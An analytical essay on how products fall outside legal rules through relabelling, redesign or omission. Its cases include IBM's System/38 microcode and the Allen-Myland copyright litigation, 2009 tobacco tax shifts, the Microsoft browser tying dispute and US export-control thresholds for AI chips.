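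Putting operating-system code in microcode made the System/38 harder to copy than IBM's mainframes. A company that wanted to compete with the mainframes had to build a processor that carried out the same fairly simple instructions, and its customers could then run IBM's operating system on it. To compete with the System/38 in the same way, it would have had to write its own database, storage manager and program translator before CPF, the System/38's operating system, could run. It would also have had little to work from, since Datapro reported in 1980 that IBM had not released the format of the machine's instructions.

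If Evans remembered the meeting correctly, Henry gave a commercial reason at the time and left it out of his account about forty years later. He could have left out a legal reason too, so his not mentioning one is weaker evidence that there was none.

The design may also have come partly from outside Rochester. Schleicher said the laboratory took its architecture from an East Coast project in which IBM planned to replace its mainframes. Henry said his group had arrived at similar ideas independently. If Schleicher was right, some of the original reasons for the design may have come from people neither interview covers.

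These three reasons explain why IBM hid the lower layers, but not why it called them "microcode" rather than a kernel or a supervisor. A legal motive could explain the name, but so could habit. Rochester's engineers already used "microcode" for code written in a processor's internal instructions. Henry described the System/32's microcode as an ordinary 16-bit vertical instruction set and said it was "nothing hard to write". When the System/38's programmers wrote far more code at the same level, they may have kept the old word. The legal motive is plausible, and both explanations could be true, but this evidence doesn't prove that IBM had a legal motive.

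### What the name changed

In 1969 IBM left its main operating systems, as system control programs, in the price of the machine, which weakens the claim that the name affected pricing. The same was true of the System/3 as late as October 1979, when Datapro's *IBM System/3* (1979) reported that users received the basic control programs at no additional cost and paid separately for compilers and utilities. If IBM had sold the System/38 on those terms, the machine's price would have included both CPF and the vertical microcode, and which of them counted as "hardware" would not have affected the bill.

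The name "microcode" could matter only because IBM had begun to charge for operating systems. Datapro called the System/38 "fully unbundled" and listed CPF among the most important of its separately priced program products. In its introductory manual, IBM (1982) listed CPF first among the program products and put the machine under a separate heading. IBM now had to separate the operating-system functions it priced from those it did not, and it used the Machine Interface as the boundary.

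The usual story needs to change, because the 1969 unbundling exempted operating systems and so gave IBM no reason to disguise one as hardware. A legal or commercial reason would have to come from IBM's later decision to charge for operating systems. But by then IBM liked charging for them, so it is less obvious why it would want to leave half of one out of the priced product.

IBM may have had several reasons to call this code microcode. If IBM had treated the vertical microcode as a system control program, its practice would have been to give the code away without a licence, which had already benefited makers of compatible machines. If IBM had sold it as a program product, customers could have asked to buy it without the machine, and IBM would have come under pressure to document the internal instruction set on which it ran. That would have made the processor harder to change, so the legal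 and technical motives may have been more closely related than they look. A separate product would also have had to make a profit, a requirement that did not apply to code inside the machine. In the 1985 interview with Hugh Williams and Burton Grad for the Computer History Museum, one of them recalled that IBM had to make a profit on every piece of software it priced, and called this "a legal constraint".

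These advantages make a deliberate choice believable, but they are a reconstruction. No known memo or testimony shows IBM's managers weighing the three options for the vertical microcode.

The effect on what customers paid was probably small. A System/38 could not run any program without its vertical microcode, so every buyer would have paid for that code whether it was included in the hardware charge or priced separately. The division did put the code on a different price schedule. Datapro's *IBM System/38* (1984) reported that IBM had raised the system's monthly lease and rental charges by about 8%. It separately reported that IBM had introduced an optional one-time charge for certain licensed programs. Schleicher said he should be embarrassed to tell how much profit there was in the System/38. Some of that profit presumably came from software included in the hardware price, but he didn't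 say how much, and he also said the machine appealed to large companies at the expensive end of the market.

Competitors had more to lose, because they could not offer a System/38 owner a cheaper database or storage manager to replace the one in the vertical microcode. But the closed interface was enough to shut them out. They would still have been excluded if IBM had called the code an operating system, kept its internal interfaces secret and refused to sell it separately. The word "microcode" could have mattered only if someone had challenged the arrangement, by giving IBM an argument that the code was part of the computer.

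There is no sign that the name affected regulation. No rule in force in 1978 required IBM to price software separately, so the vertical microcode did not have to meet any legal definition of "hardware". IBM later dropped the word "microcode" and renamed the two layers Licensed Internal Code. Svalgaard, another contributor to the users' mailing list, thought the reason was that customers owned their hardware and would also own the microcode if it counted as hardware.

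## How courts classified microcode

In the 1980s Allen-Myland, an engineering firm that altered IBM mainframes for their owners, challenged IBM over the microcode in a large mainframe rather than the System/38. Allen-Myland said the microcode was part of the machine and IBM said it was copyrighted software, the reverse of what the usual story would predict.

Judge Thomas O'Neill decided *Allen-Myland v. International Business Machines Corp* (U.S. District Court, E.D. Pennsylvania, 1990) without a jury. The two main questions were whether the microcode was a program that copyright protects, and whether a 1956 court order requiring IBM to sell machines and parts on reasonable terms also limited what IBM could do with the microcode.

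### A million lines of "microcode"

IBM introduced the 3090 in 1985 as its fastest line of mainframes. Alongside the main processor, it had a smaller computer, the processor controller, which started the machine, monitored its performance, recovered from errors and ran diagnostic tests. The controller's software, the "3090 microcode", consisted of a modified version of IBM's VM operating system and various application programs. It had more than one million lines of code and took IBM's staff about 1,500 person-years to develop.

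Most of this was not microcode by the strict definition. The System/38's vertical microcode came closer, because it carried out the instructions in customers' programs, while the 3090's supervised the main processor from a separate computer. O'Neill described the 3090's code as computer software that the parties called microcode.

The microcode had to match each machine's exact configuration, so nobody could alter a 3090 without changing its microcode. Allen-Myland reconfigured machines, turning one model into another, and split large machines into two smaller ones.

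Splitting a Model 400E was profitable because IBM priced its machines by performance, which it said competition forced it to do. A 400E was essentially two Model 200Es joined by some extra hardware. It ran at 59 million instructions per second, while two separate 200Es ran at 33 million each, so the two were worth more than one 400E.

| | Price |
|---|---|
| One Model 400E | $8,375,000 |
| Parts needed to split it | $279,000 |
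| Total for two 200Es made by splitting | $8,654,000 |
| Two 200Es bought from IBM | $9,000,000 |
| Saving | $346,000 |

IBM then charged $333,000 for the extra microcode, which cut the saving to $13,000 before labour. IBM's labour raised the charge to $350,000, so the customer paid $4,000 more than two new machines would have cost.

The extra copies were necessary because every full 3090 system held two, one in use and one on standby. IBM calculated that a machine with one controller and one copy would fail about once a year, while a machine with two of each would fail about once every 182.5 years. A customer could give each half of a split machine one of the original copies, but IBM would certify only fully duplicated systems for its maintenance service.

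IBM charged $420 for each tape of microcode used in a reconfiguration, up to a total of $2,100, but listed the code at no charge with a new machine. The price therefore depended almost entirely on what the customer wanted to do with the computer.

Allen-Myland avoided the charges by making its own copies. It built a library of nearly 500 tapes, sometimes combined pieces from several customers' machines, and attached labels that imitated IBM's. It carried out numerous reconfigurations and four splits this way, with all the splits involving 400Es. It had sued IBM on antitrust grounds in 1985, and IBM counterclaimed for copyright infringement.

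### Could IBM have written the code differently?

American copyright law defines a computer program as a set of statements or instructions for use "directly or indirectly in a computer" to bring about a result. This definition includes none of the four everyday tests of hardware, such as how hard the code is to change.

O'Neill relied on *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), in which the appeals court above him had held that copyright protects programs both as people write them and in the form a machine executes. The case concerned Apple's operating system programs, and Franklin wanted to be compatible with software written for the Apple II. The appeals court reasoned that if someone could write a different program that did the same job, Apple's program was one expression of an idea, and copyright protected it. The court dismissed Franklin's wish for compatibility as only "a commercial and competitive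 objective".

Allen-Myland conceded that some of the microcode was copyrightable, but argued that one of the five tapes on which IBM supplied it was mostly a parts list in code that no human could read. O'Neill replied that the tape was part of a single work. IBM had divided the code among five tapes for convenience in manufacturing, and their contents mixed together when the machine loaded them into memory.

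Allen-Myland's better argument was that if nobody could alter a 3090 without altering its microcode, copyright in the code gave IBM control over the machine, a useful object rather than a piece of writing. O'Neill answered with the test from *Apple v. Franklin*, noting that IBM could have used another operating system, another programming language or a different arrangement of the program's tables. He held that it was irrelevant whether a competitor could afford to write a substitute, because otherwise the law would protect cheap, simple programs and leave the most expensive ones open to copying.

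That reasoning is sound but limited, and it was little practical help to Allen-Myland. With revenue that had grown to $50 million a year, the company was not going to spend 1,500 person-years on a replacement. The test determines whether IBM had a copyright, and any limit on how IBM used it had to come from other rules.

Allen-Myland's other copyright defences failed too:

- **Fair use.** The copying was commercial, and it often took the whole work.
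- **Repair.** Patent law lets the owner of a patented machine replace an unpatented part, but here the replaced part was itself the protected work.
- **The owner's right to copy.** The owner of a program may copy it in order to run it, or as an archive. Allen-Myland's copies ran other machines.
- **IBM's past tolerance.** Allen-Myland said IBM had let it copy the microcode of earlier mainframes. O'Neill compared IBM to a playwright, who can ignore the copying of one play and sue over the next. It didn't matter that the old and new code did the same job.

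He also rejected a claim that the code was in the public domain. He contrasted it with the microcode in *NEC v. Intel* (1989), where a federal court in California held that Intel had forfeited its copyright because 10.6% of the microcode it distributed carried no copyright notice. IBM had put a notice on every copy. Intel's microcode fit the strict sense of the word much more closely than the 3090's did, and the finding that Intel forfeited its copyright implies that such code could be copyrighted.

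### What the 1956 decree covered

The government sued IBM for monopoly in 1952, long before the better-known suit of 1969. The two sides settled, and a federal court in New York made their agreement a binding final judgment, known as a consent decree, in *United States v. IBM* (1956), without a trial or any admission by IBM. The decree required IBM to offer its machines for sale as well as for lease, sell spare parts, maintain machines that other people owned, and license its patents. According to Wiener, a journalist who followed the trade in used IBM machines, the decree led to the independent businesses that leased and resold them. Allen-Myland worked mostly for these businesses.

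The decree defined an "electronic data processing machine" as a machine or device, with its attachments, used mainly in a data processing system. Its definition of such a system mentions instructions only as something the system may be able to store. The decree has no provision on software or copyright.

Allen-Myland was not a party to the decree and could not enforce it, but could use it as a defense only. If IBM had "caused or brought about" the copying by breaking the decree, IBM could not sue over that copying. Allen-Myland cited several of the decree's provisions.

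| Provision | O'Neill's ruling on the 3090 microcode |
|---|---|
| IBM must offer its machines for sale | No breach. The code was a necessary element of the system, but not itself a machine |
| IBM must not confine customers to leasing | No evidence that it had |
| IBM must sell repair and replacement parts at reasonable prices | No breach. The extra copies equipped an additional machine, so they repaired and replaced nothing |
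| IBM must supply manuals at cost | No breach. The provision does not concern hardware or software |
| IBM must not prohibit alterations to its machines, or "in any way" subject them to its control or approval | Breach, in the case of splits |

IBM broke the last provision through the price it charged for microcode. Two IBM executives testified that the company had set the charge to close the price gap between one large machine and two small ones, and IBM's own economist said the company wanted to shut off that "arbitrage route". Enforcing a copyright was not in itself a breach. O'Neill reasoned that the decree would not have needed separate terms on patent licences if it had taken away all of IBM's intellectual property in the parts of its machines.

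IBM replied that it also had to recover the cost of developing the code, but it never told the court what that cost was. O'Neill therefore barred IBM from suing over the four splits. IBM could keep charging the $333,000, but while it did, it could not enforce its copyright against people who copied the code for that kind of split.

IBM won on the reconfigurations because anyone could buy the tapes for them cheaply. IBM had shipped Allen-Myland's completed orders in an average of two business days, so it had not driven the company to copy the tapes.

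IBM mainly objected that the 1956 decree does not mention software and that its drafters could not have had software copyright in mind. The Copyright Office registered no programs until 1964. IBM cited a case in which an appeals court had read "total water supply available" in an irrigation decree to exclude water that nobody could practically use until 23 years later. O'Neill answered that the phrase about water was ambiguous, while "in any way" in the IBM decree was broad but clear, and covered methods of control that did not exist in 1956.

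O'Neill's reading is persuasive, but IBM's objection was serious, because he had just declined to read the same provision as broadly as possible when he held that it left IBM's copyright intact. The two rulings are consistent only because he distinguished owning a copyright from using it to do what the decree prohibited. The result also depended on unusually frank evidence, and a company whose executives described their pricing more vaguely might have won.

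### Did the word "hardware" matter?

O'Neill could rule without deciding whether the microcode was hardware or software under the decree, because IBM accepted that the decree covered the 3090 and that nobody could split one without changing and copying the code. In 1991 Hesh Wiener wrote in Tech Monitor, a computer-industry news outlet, that the judge had not really thought the distinction important, and that microcode, whether "hardware, software or vegetable", was an intrinsic part of a mainframe.

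IBM cared more about the distinction than the judge did, and it asked the Justice Department to intervene, arguing that the court had too loosely interpreted a decree that never mentions microcode. Wiener thought this could backfire, because if the department agreed that microcode was software, it might ask IBM to publish its machines' internal specifications so that other companies could write their own microcode. In effect, IBM wanted microcode to count as software when someone copied it, but as part of the machine when someone might want to replace it.

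Allen-Myland's position served its own interests just as well. Tech Monitor reported elsewhere that the company considered microcode "part and parcel of the machine" and believed customers should be free to alter it.

The provisions on machines, parts and manuals each covered a kind of thing, so O'Neill had to determine whether the code, or a new copy of it, was that kind of thing. Each time, he concluded that it was not. The provision on alterations prohibited certain conduct by IBM, so he could apply it without deciding what microcode was. Under copyright law, the question was whether the author had real choices in writing the code. The same million lines of code could therefore be a literary work under one rule and a means of controlling a machine under another without contradiction.

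One explanation for the results is that the rules had different purposes. Copyright rewards people for writing things, while the decree was meant to loosen IBM's hold on machines after they left its factory. But O'Neill didn't rely on the decree's purpose. He followed a Supreme Court ruling that a consent decree has no purpose of its own, because the two sides wanted opposite things and the text is only what they agreed on. The purpose mattered earlier, when the drafters chose to prohibit control "in any way" instead of listing the methods they knew about.

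The assessment of IBM's pricing also depended on which law applied. In 1988 O'Neill had found a similar way of pricing upgrades reasonable under antitrust law, and he now called that an "entirely separate" inquiry. He rejected a claim that the microcode charge wrongfully interfered with Allen-Myland's business, because IBM charged everyone the same. Allen-Myland also still owed $324,000 for one of IBM's split packages, because it had known the price when it ordered the package.

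### What became of the rulings

Tech Monitor reported the 1990 decision as mainly a victory for IBM, and most of the disputed work had indeed been reconfigurations. The later ruling on remedies was more favourable to Allen-Myland. In *Allen-Myland, Inc. v. International Business Machines Corp*, O'Neill (1991) held that the company had copied intentionally but had not wilfully infringed, because it reasonably believed the decree protected it. However, he refused to limit damages to $420 a tape and appointed a special master to assess Allen-Myland's profits from the copying.

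On appeal, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit (1994) threw out the 1988 antitrust judgment in *Allen-Myland*, mainly because O'Neill had defined IBM's market too broadly, and sent that claim back to him. Tech Monitor reported that in December 1994 the Supreme Court refused IBM's request to review the decision. The appeal did not concern the microcode rulings, so they carry only the authority of a single trial court.

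### From microcode to Licensed Internal Code

In July 1988, during the case, IBM changed its sales contract for the 3090 and moved the microcode into a new category, Licensed Internal Code (LIC). Under the new terms, IBM owned every copy and still supplied the code at "no charge". The machine's owner received a licence to run the code on that machine and to make a backup if IBM had not supplied one. The owner could not modify the code or translate it back into readable form, and the licence ended when the owner gave up the machine.

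In 1969 IBM's planners concluded that the company could not license a program without pricing it separately, but IBM later licensed its internal code (LIC) without a separate price. Changes in the law probably explain part of the reversal. Since 1969 Congress had adopted new copyright rules for programs, and *Apple v. Franklin* had confirmed that those rules protected operating systems. Calling the code "no charge" was also a little misleading, since IBM testified that it recovered the cost of developing the microcode when it first sold each machine.

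The copyright statute gives some support to Svalgaard's guess that IBM dropped the word "microcode" so that customers would not own the code. The right to adapt a program or make an archival copy belongs to the "owner" of a copy. The commission that drafted the provision had proposed "rightful possessor", but Congress replaced it with the narrower "owner". A customer with only a licence therefore has a weaker claim to those rights.

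Allen-Myland made a similar accusation in court, saying IBM knew that its copyright position was credible only if customers did not own the microcode. O'Neill disagreed. He noted that someone who buys a book may not print copies to sell, so it made no difference here whether IBM had sold the code or licensed it. The new wording might have mattered more against a customer who only wanted to adapt the code on one machine.

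IBM soon used LIC to control machines in other ways. In 1991 Tech Monitor reported new rules for the AS/400, the System/38's successor, which tied the code to the serial numbers of a particular processor and frame. An independent company that replaced a processor had to write to IBM for a new tape. The tape was free, but it took three to six weeks if the machine had crossed a border, and the rules applied even to machines IBM had already sold. Supplying the tape free avoids the pricing problem in *Allen-Myland*, but a company that has to ask IBM for it is arguably still subject to IBM's approval.

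The category also grew. IBM's *Agreement for Licensed Internal Code* (2004) lists microcode, start-up code, utility programs, device drivers and diagnostics, and adds "any other code delivered with an IBM machine" to make it perform its specified functions. It excludes only code that comes under a separate licence. The definition has almost no technical content, because IBM can move a program into or out of the category by changing the contract that comes with it.

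The 2004 agreement also covers processors, memory and other capacity that IBM builds into a machine but leaves switched off until the customer pays, so a buyer can own a processor without having the right to use it. LIC contains the locks that keep this capacity off, and the customer must agree not to get around them.

IBM now uses the term "Machine Code", which it defines on a support page last changed in May 2024. The term covers Licensed Internal Code (LIC) and all other code provided for a machine, except code under another licence, such as IBM's operating systems. It also covers passwords and the records and data that the code uses.

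IBM has not always been able to tighten its machine-code licence terms as far as it wanted. It announced a plan to block the transfer of these licences unless the new customer signed an acceptance agreement, but dropped the plan a year later, according to *Nevermind About That Power, Mainframe Microcode Contract* (Morgan, 2014).

### Operating systems and the end of the decree

IBM tried to get rid of the 1956 decree in the mid-1980s, but computer lessors helped persuade the Justice Department to keep it. In 1994, IBM asked the court to end the decree. That raised a question O'Neill had not needed to answer, which was whether the decree applied to operating systems that IBM sold as separate products.

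IBM emphasised that the government's original complaint had focused on tabulating machines, the punched-card equipment that came before computers. The U.S. Department of Justice replied that the decree's own terms covered electronic data processing, meaning the computer industry. IBM presumably also argued that the government would have had less reason to challenge its software pricing in the 1969 suit if the decree had already regulated that pricing. In a brief against IBM, the department maintained that the 1969 case "sheds no light" on whether the decree applied to operating systems.

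In July 1996 the U.S. Department of Justice (1996) tentatively agreed to a settlement that would phase out, over five years, the decree's remaining provisions on the AS/400 and on IBM's System/390 mainframes. This removed most of the need to answer the question. The department wanted a gradual phase-out to protect customers and competitors who had invested in reliance on the decree. An organisation of computer service companies objected to losing the rules on spare parts and maintenance manuals. Judge Griesa rejected the objection and approved the phase-out, finding that the restraints on how IBM sold spare parts did not promote healthy competition.

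## Three ways a product ends up outside a rule

IBM could reclassify a program just by changing its contract. Other products leave a rule's scope because their makers modify them, and some were never covered because the rule's writers had not thought of them.

Relabelling takes a product out of a rule's scope by changing only its name or category. Redesign does so by changing the product itself, often so that it falls just under a threshold. Omission means that the rule's categories don't cover the product because the drafters did not foresee it.

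| | Did the product change? | Did its maker act because of the rule? | Does leaving it out defeat the rule's purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | No | Yes | Nearly always |
| Redesign | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Omission | It is usually a new product | No | Sometimes |

A relabelled product does everything it did before, so any good reason for covering it still applies. Redesign, however, may be exactly what the regulators wanted. Suppose a park bans vehicles louder than 60 decibels. A company that builds a quieter vehicle escapes the ban by reducing the noise, as the ban intended. A company that only points the exhaust away from the warden's meter has also changed its product, but the park is as noisy as before.

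Motive is often the hardest of these to establish. The System/38 may involve both relabelling and redesign, since IBM chose the word "microcode" and the level of the Machine Interface, but IBM's motives remain uncertain.

### One tobacco tax, three escapes

A 2009 American law that raised federal tobacco taxes produced an example of each of the three ways. The law taxed cigarettes, roll-your-own tobacco and small cigars at one rate, and pipe tobacco and some large cigars at lower rates, according to *Tobacco Taxes* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

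Makers of roll-your-own tobacco began selling pipe tobacco. One company changed the cut and the label, but its representative acknowledged that there was no real difference, according to *Tobacco Firms Exploit Legal Loopholes To Avoid Higher Taxes* (International Business Times). GAO's 2012 report *Tobacco Taxes* found that monthly sales of pipe tobacco rose from about 240,000 pounds in January 2009 to over 3 million in September 2011, while sales of roll-your-own fell from about 2 million pounds to 315,000. Although the cut did change, this is still relabelling in substance, because the new cut made no difference to anything the tax was about.

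Many makers of small cigars redesigned them to weigh slightly more. By law, a small cigar weighs three pounds or less per thousand, or about 1.4 grams each, and a large cigar differs only in weighing more, as the advocacy group CCAGW noted in *Tobacco Excise Taxes Burn Down Federal Revenues*. GAO found that over the same period, monthly sales of small cigars dropped from about 430 million to 60 million, while sales of large ones rose from 411 million to over a billion.

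Annika McGinnis of Reuters reported in *Tobacco tax law cost U.S. billions in revenue* that three manufacturers told GAO they had switched from roll-your-own to pipe tobacco to stay competitive. GAO estimated that both shifts had cost $2.6 billion to $3.7 billion in revenue by February 2014.

E-cigarettes and nicotine pouches are an example of omission. GAO noted in 2025 that the federal government taxes neither. Both are different products from those in the 2009 categories, not altered or relabeled versions of them.

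Each way of avoiding a rule needs a different response. A tax inspector can ignore the label on a bag of tobacco if some physical difference shows which kind it is. That would not help with the heavier cigar, which meets the definition of a large cigar, so Congress would have to change the definition or remove the tax advantage of meeting it. GAO suggested removing the tax advantage, for instance by taxing roll-your-own and pipe tobacco equally. Equal rates for small and large cigars would likewise remove the tax reason to make cigars heavier.

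Equal tax rates for smoking products would still leave out e-cigarettes, and Congress would first have to decide whether it wants to tax them. Leaving them untaxed may defeat the purpose of a tax meant to raise money, though GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2025) described their effect on sales of traditional products as unknown. It might even help if the tax is meant to discourage smoking, because smokers would have an untaxed alternative.

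### Vehicles in the park

Omission is hard to prevent because general words do not settle every case. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word needs a core of settled meaning for people to communicate with it. Around the core lies a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others, and human invention keeps producing more of them. Logic alone cannot settle these cases, so someone has to decide them, and a sound decision depends partly on what the law ought to be.

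Hart later called this feature of rules their "open texture". In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he attributed it to a limit on how much guidance general language can give.

According to Frederick Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), the aeroplane example almost certainly came from a real case. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court decided that an aeroplane was not a "vehicle" under a federal law against taking stolen vehicles across state lines. That looks like pure omission, since aeroplanes are not designed to get round a law on car theft.

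If Hart is right, relabelling should seldom work on a product in the core, because a car is a vehicle whatever its owner calls it. It worked for tobacco because there was so little difference between pipe tobacco and roll-your-own.

In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller objected that even the clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller thought cars seem easy only because a noisy car would defeat any purpose the rule is likely to have, such as quiet or pedestrian safety. A reviewer of Schauer's essay, writing in the online legal scholarship journal Jotwell, noted that most legal theorists appear to side with Hart, but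 finished the essay agreeing with Fuller.

Fuller's truck is a good reason to consider a rule's purpose as well as its words, but applying a purpose can be debatable too. A silent electric scooter wouldn't disturb the quiet of a park but could endanger walkers, so whether the rule should cover it depends on whether the rule is meant to prevent noise or injuries.

### Deciding in advance or afterwards

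Lawmakers can try to settle such cases beforehand or leave them for later. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) uses this choice to distinguish two kinds of law. Lawmakers set the content of a rule before people act, while a court or an agency sets the content of a standard afterwards. For example, "three pounds per thousand" is a rule, whereas a tax on "cigars that people smoke in place of cigarettes" would be a standard.

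Kaplow argued that a rule usually costs more to write than a standard, because someone has to work out the answer in advance, but is cheaper for people to follow and for courts to apply. If a rule costs $1 million more to write and saves $500 each time someone applies it, the savings cover the extra cost after 2,000 uses. Rules are therefore better than standards for situations that come up often in much the same form, but not for rare or varied ones.

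Kaplow also separated when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is. The common complaint that rules catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones applies mostly to simple rules, and lawmakers can write more complicated ones.

One objection is that this comparison overstates the advantages of rules when makers can redesign their products. A maker who knows exactly where the line is can design a product to fall just outside it, and a more detailed rule offers more lines to choose from. The three-pound limit was easy to apply and left almost no borderline cases, but that clarity also made it easy to avoid. Standards have a weakness too, because the right answer may depend on what compliance would have cost, and the maker usually knows far more about that than the court does.

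### Regulatory arbitrage

Lawyers call much of this behaviour regulatory arbitrage. Victor Fleischer (2010), in *Regulatory Arbitrage*, described it as using a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment. The parties restructure the deal to reduce regulatory costs "without unduly altering the underlying economics". Fleischer argued that this shifts the costs of regulation away from the rich and well advised and undermines the rule of law by making conduct less transparent.

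Fleischer's definition, though written about deals, also applies to products. It fits relabelled tobacco and the slightly heavier cigar, but not the quieter vehicle, which changed in the respect that the park cared about. Omission differs from both because the maker has not restructured anything. Elizabeth Pollman's *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (2019) describes a "legal mismatch" that can arise from new business models and inventions. Its examples of arbitrage are more deliberate, such as Uber organising its affairs so that its workers count as non-employees.

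Ordinary arbitrage tends to eliminate its own profits, because traders buy where a thing is cheap and sell where it is expensive until the prices meet. Frank Partnoy's *The Law of Two Prices* (2019) points out that the profits from regulatory arbitrage persist. In his example, a financial institution pays a total of $101 to hold a $100 share, because of the capital it must set aside, but only $100.50 to hold an equivalent derivative. Trading cannot close that gap, which lasts until someone changes the regulation. Tobacco is a good example, since GAO found in 2025 that the shifts of 2009 had continued.

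Partnoy objects that earlier scholars had no general way to tell when arbitrage is wrong. They had mostly assumed arbitrage was "perfectly legal" and sometimes harmful. He suggested asking, among other things, whether the people involved reasonably believed their transaction deserved the better treatment. A company that admits its two tobaccos are the same would have trouble passing that test.

When different laws classify the same product differently, that is weak evidence of anything improper. Emily Cauble's *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies* (2017) considers financial instruments that count as debt for tax and as equity for bank regulation, and concludes that inconsistency is not necessarily a problem in itself. Judge O'Neill's rulings on IBM's microcode support that conclusion.

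Ian Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, complains that some people use "regulatory arbitrage" for every kind of legal avoidance, which encourages the view that all regulation is futile. The park's noise limit is a small counterexample to that view, since one of the two companies that escaped the limit also made the park quieter.

### When the law changes the engineering

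A definition can also affect how engineers build products. This issue arose in the government's antitrust case against Microsoft, which had built its web browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows 98 so that neither would run without the other. Antitrust law restricts tying one product to another, so the court had to decide whether Windows and the browser were separate products.

The precedents conflicted on whether Windows and Internet Explorer were one product or two. Under the Supreme Court's test, they were two if customers wanted them separately, and many did. But in 1998 a federal appeals court, interpreting an earlier settlement with Microsoft, had accepted integration that plausibly benefited consumers, which made them one product. The trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, asked the law professor Lawrence Lessig for a brief on how tying law applies to software.

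Lessig warned that if courts were more lenient toward products joined in code than toward products joined by contract, firms would join them in code. A contract that forbids computer makers to remove a browser can have the same effect on competition as an operating system that breaks when the browser is removed. Lessig thought code deserved at least as much suspicion as contracts, because programmers can shape software almost as they please and outsiders cannot easily see how.

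He wanted a test neutral between the two methods. *An Antitrust Rule for Software Integration* (J. Gregory Sidak, 2001) describes how it would have worked. Courts would identify a software product by the functions that consumers value separately, however the code was arranged. They would presume that a new combination was a single product unless it posed a special danger to competition. One such danger was that the added program might become a partial substitute for the main one, as a browser might for an operating system. Even then, the seller would be safe if customers could remove the added program.

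Herbert Hovenkamp, who edited a standard antitrust treatise, preferred a test that treated two programs as one product whenever their code was too mixed for a buyer to separate. He admitted that "any software producer can comply with it by interspersing code", but he thought forcing programs apart would be worse because it would lose most of the advantages of combining them.

Sidak, who had been a consultant to Microsoft, similarly replied to Lessig that shared code saves development costs and disk space, and that other companies' programs can use it too. Windows and its applications also used Internet Explorer's code for functions unrelated to browsing, so removing all of it would disable Windows. Sidak argued that code one person considers strategic may be what another considers superior efficiency, and that Lessig's test would make judges answer questions of product design that the appeals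 court had thought them badly equipped to answer.

Sidak is right that integration often has real benefits, but this does not answer Lessig's main objection, which was to making the browser impossible to remove. Sharing code may be efficient even if preventing removal adds no benefit. The government's own economist conceded that virtually every software design can plausibly claim some benefit, so a court that asks only for a plausible benefit will block very few designs. Sidak's point about judges is harder to answer. Lessig's test would have required them to decide what counts as a function and when one program partly replaces another, and Sidak could not find "partial substitute" defined in any major economics text.

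In 2001 the appeals court set aside Jackson's ruling on tying and called for a fuller weighing of benefits and harms. It also held that Microsoft had unlawfully protected its monopoly, partly by mixing the browser's code with Windows code. The government then dropped the tying claim, and the courts never finally decided whether the browser and Windows were one product.

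## Covered compute: chips, computers and clusters

American export controls on AI chips use numerical criteria, which avoids most arguments like the one over Windows and its browser. An exporter multiplies together a few figures from a chip's specifications and compares the result with a threshold. The result depends on the chip's design rather than its name, so Nvidia has redesigned its chips several times since 2022 to keep selling to China.

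The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, keeps a list of products that exporters need a licence to ship to certain countries. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS gave advanced chips their own entry on the list, numbered 3A090, and linked these chips to China's efforts to modernise its military. A companion entry, 4A090, covers computers that contain such chips.

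### Measuring a chip

BIS measures chips by the multiplications and additions that neural networks need. It counts one of each as two operations, as chip makers do in their data sheets. The main measure in 3A090, total processing performance (TPP), is:

TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second (in trillions) × bit length

The first two terms together give the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Many AI chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by bit length gives roughly the same TPP for either format. If the results differ, the highest one counts.

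The speed in the formula is a theoretical peak. Nvidia's data sheets often quote a figure "with sparsity", which assumes the chip can skip half the multiplications because the weights are zero. TPP uses the lower figure without sparsity, so the 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second that Nvidia advertises for its H100 count as 989 trillion.

The entry's other measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. Only silicon made with three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area. BIS added this measure in 2023 because a buyer could otherwise get the same total performance from a larger number of smaller chips.

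| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b | 2,400 or more, but under 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but under 5.92 |
| b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but under 5.92 |

These thresholds date from 2023 and appear to be still in force in December 2026. BIS changed the rules again in November 2026, but the changes listed in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, concern who needs a licence and do not change the performance thresholds.

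The next table applies the formulas to five Nvidia chips. The H20's figures are those analysts reported when it appeared, and its density is calculated assuming it uses the same silicon die as the H100.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Silicon area (mm²) | Performance density | Speed of links to other chips (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 600 |
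| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 400 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,830 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,830 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | 900 |

The A100 is only 4% above the TPP threshold of 4,800 and 2% above the density threshold of 5.92, which suggests that BIS chose both numbers with the A100 in mind. The H100's TPP and density are each more than three times the threshold.

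The H20 falls just outside paragraph b. Its TPP is 32 points (1.3%) short of 2,400, and its density is 9% short of 3.2. Exceeding either figure would have brought it under the rule.

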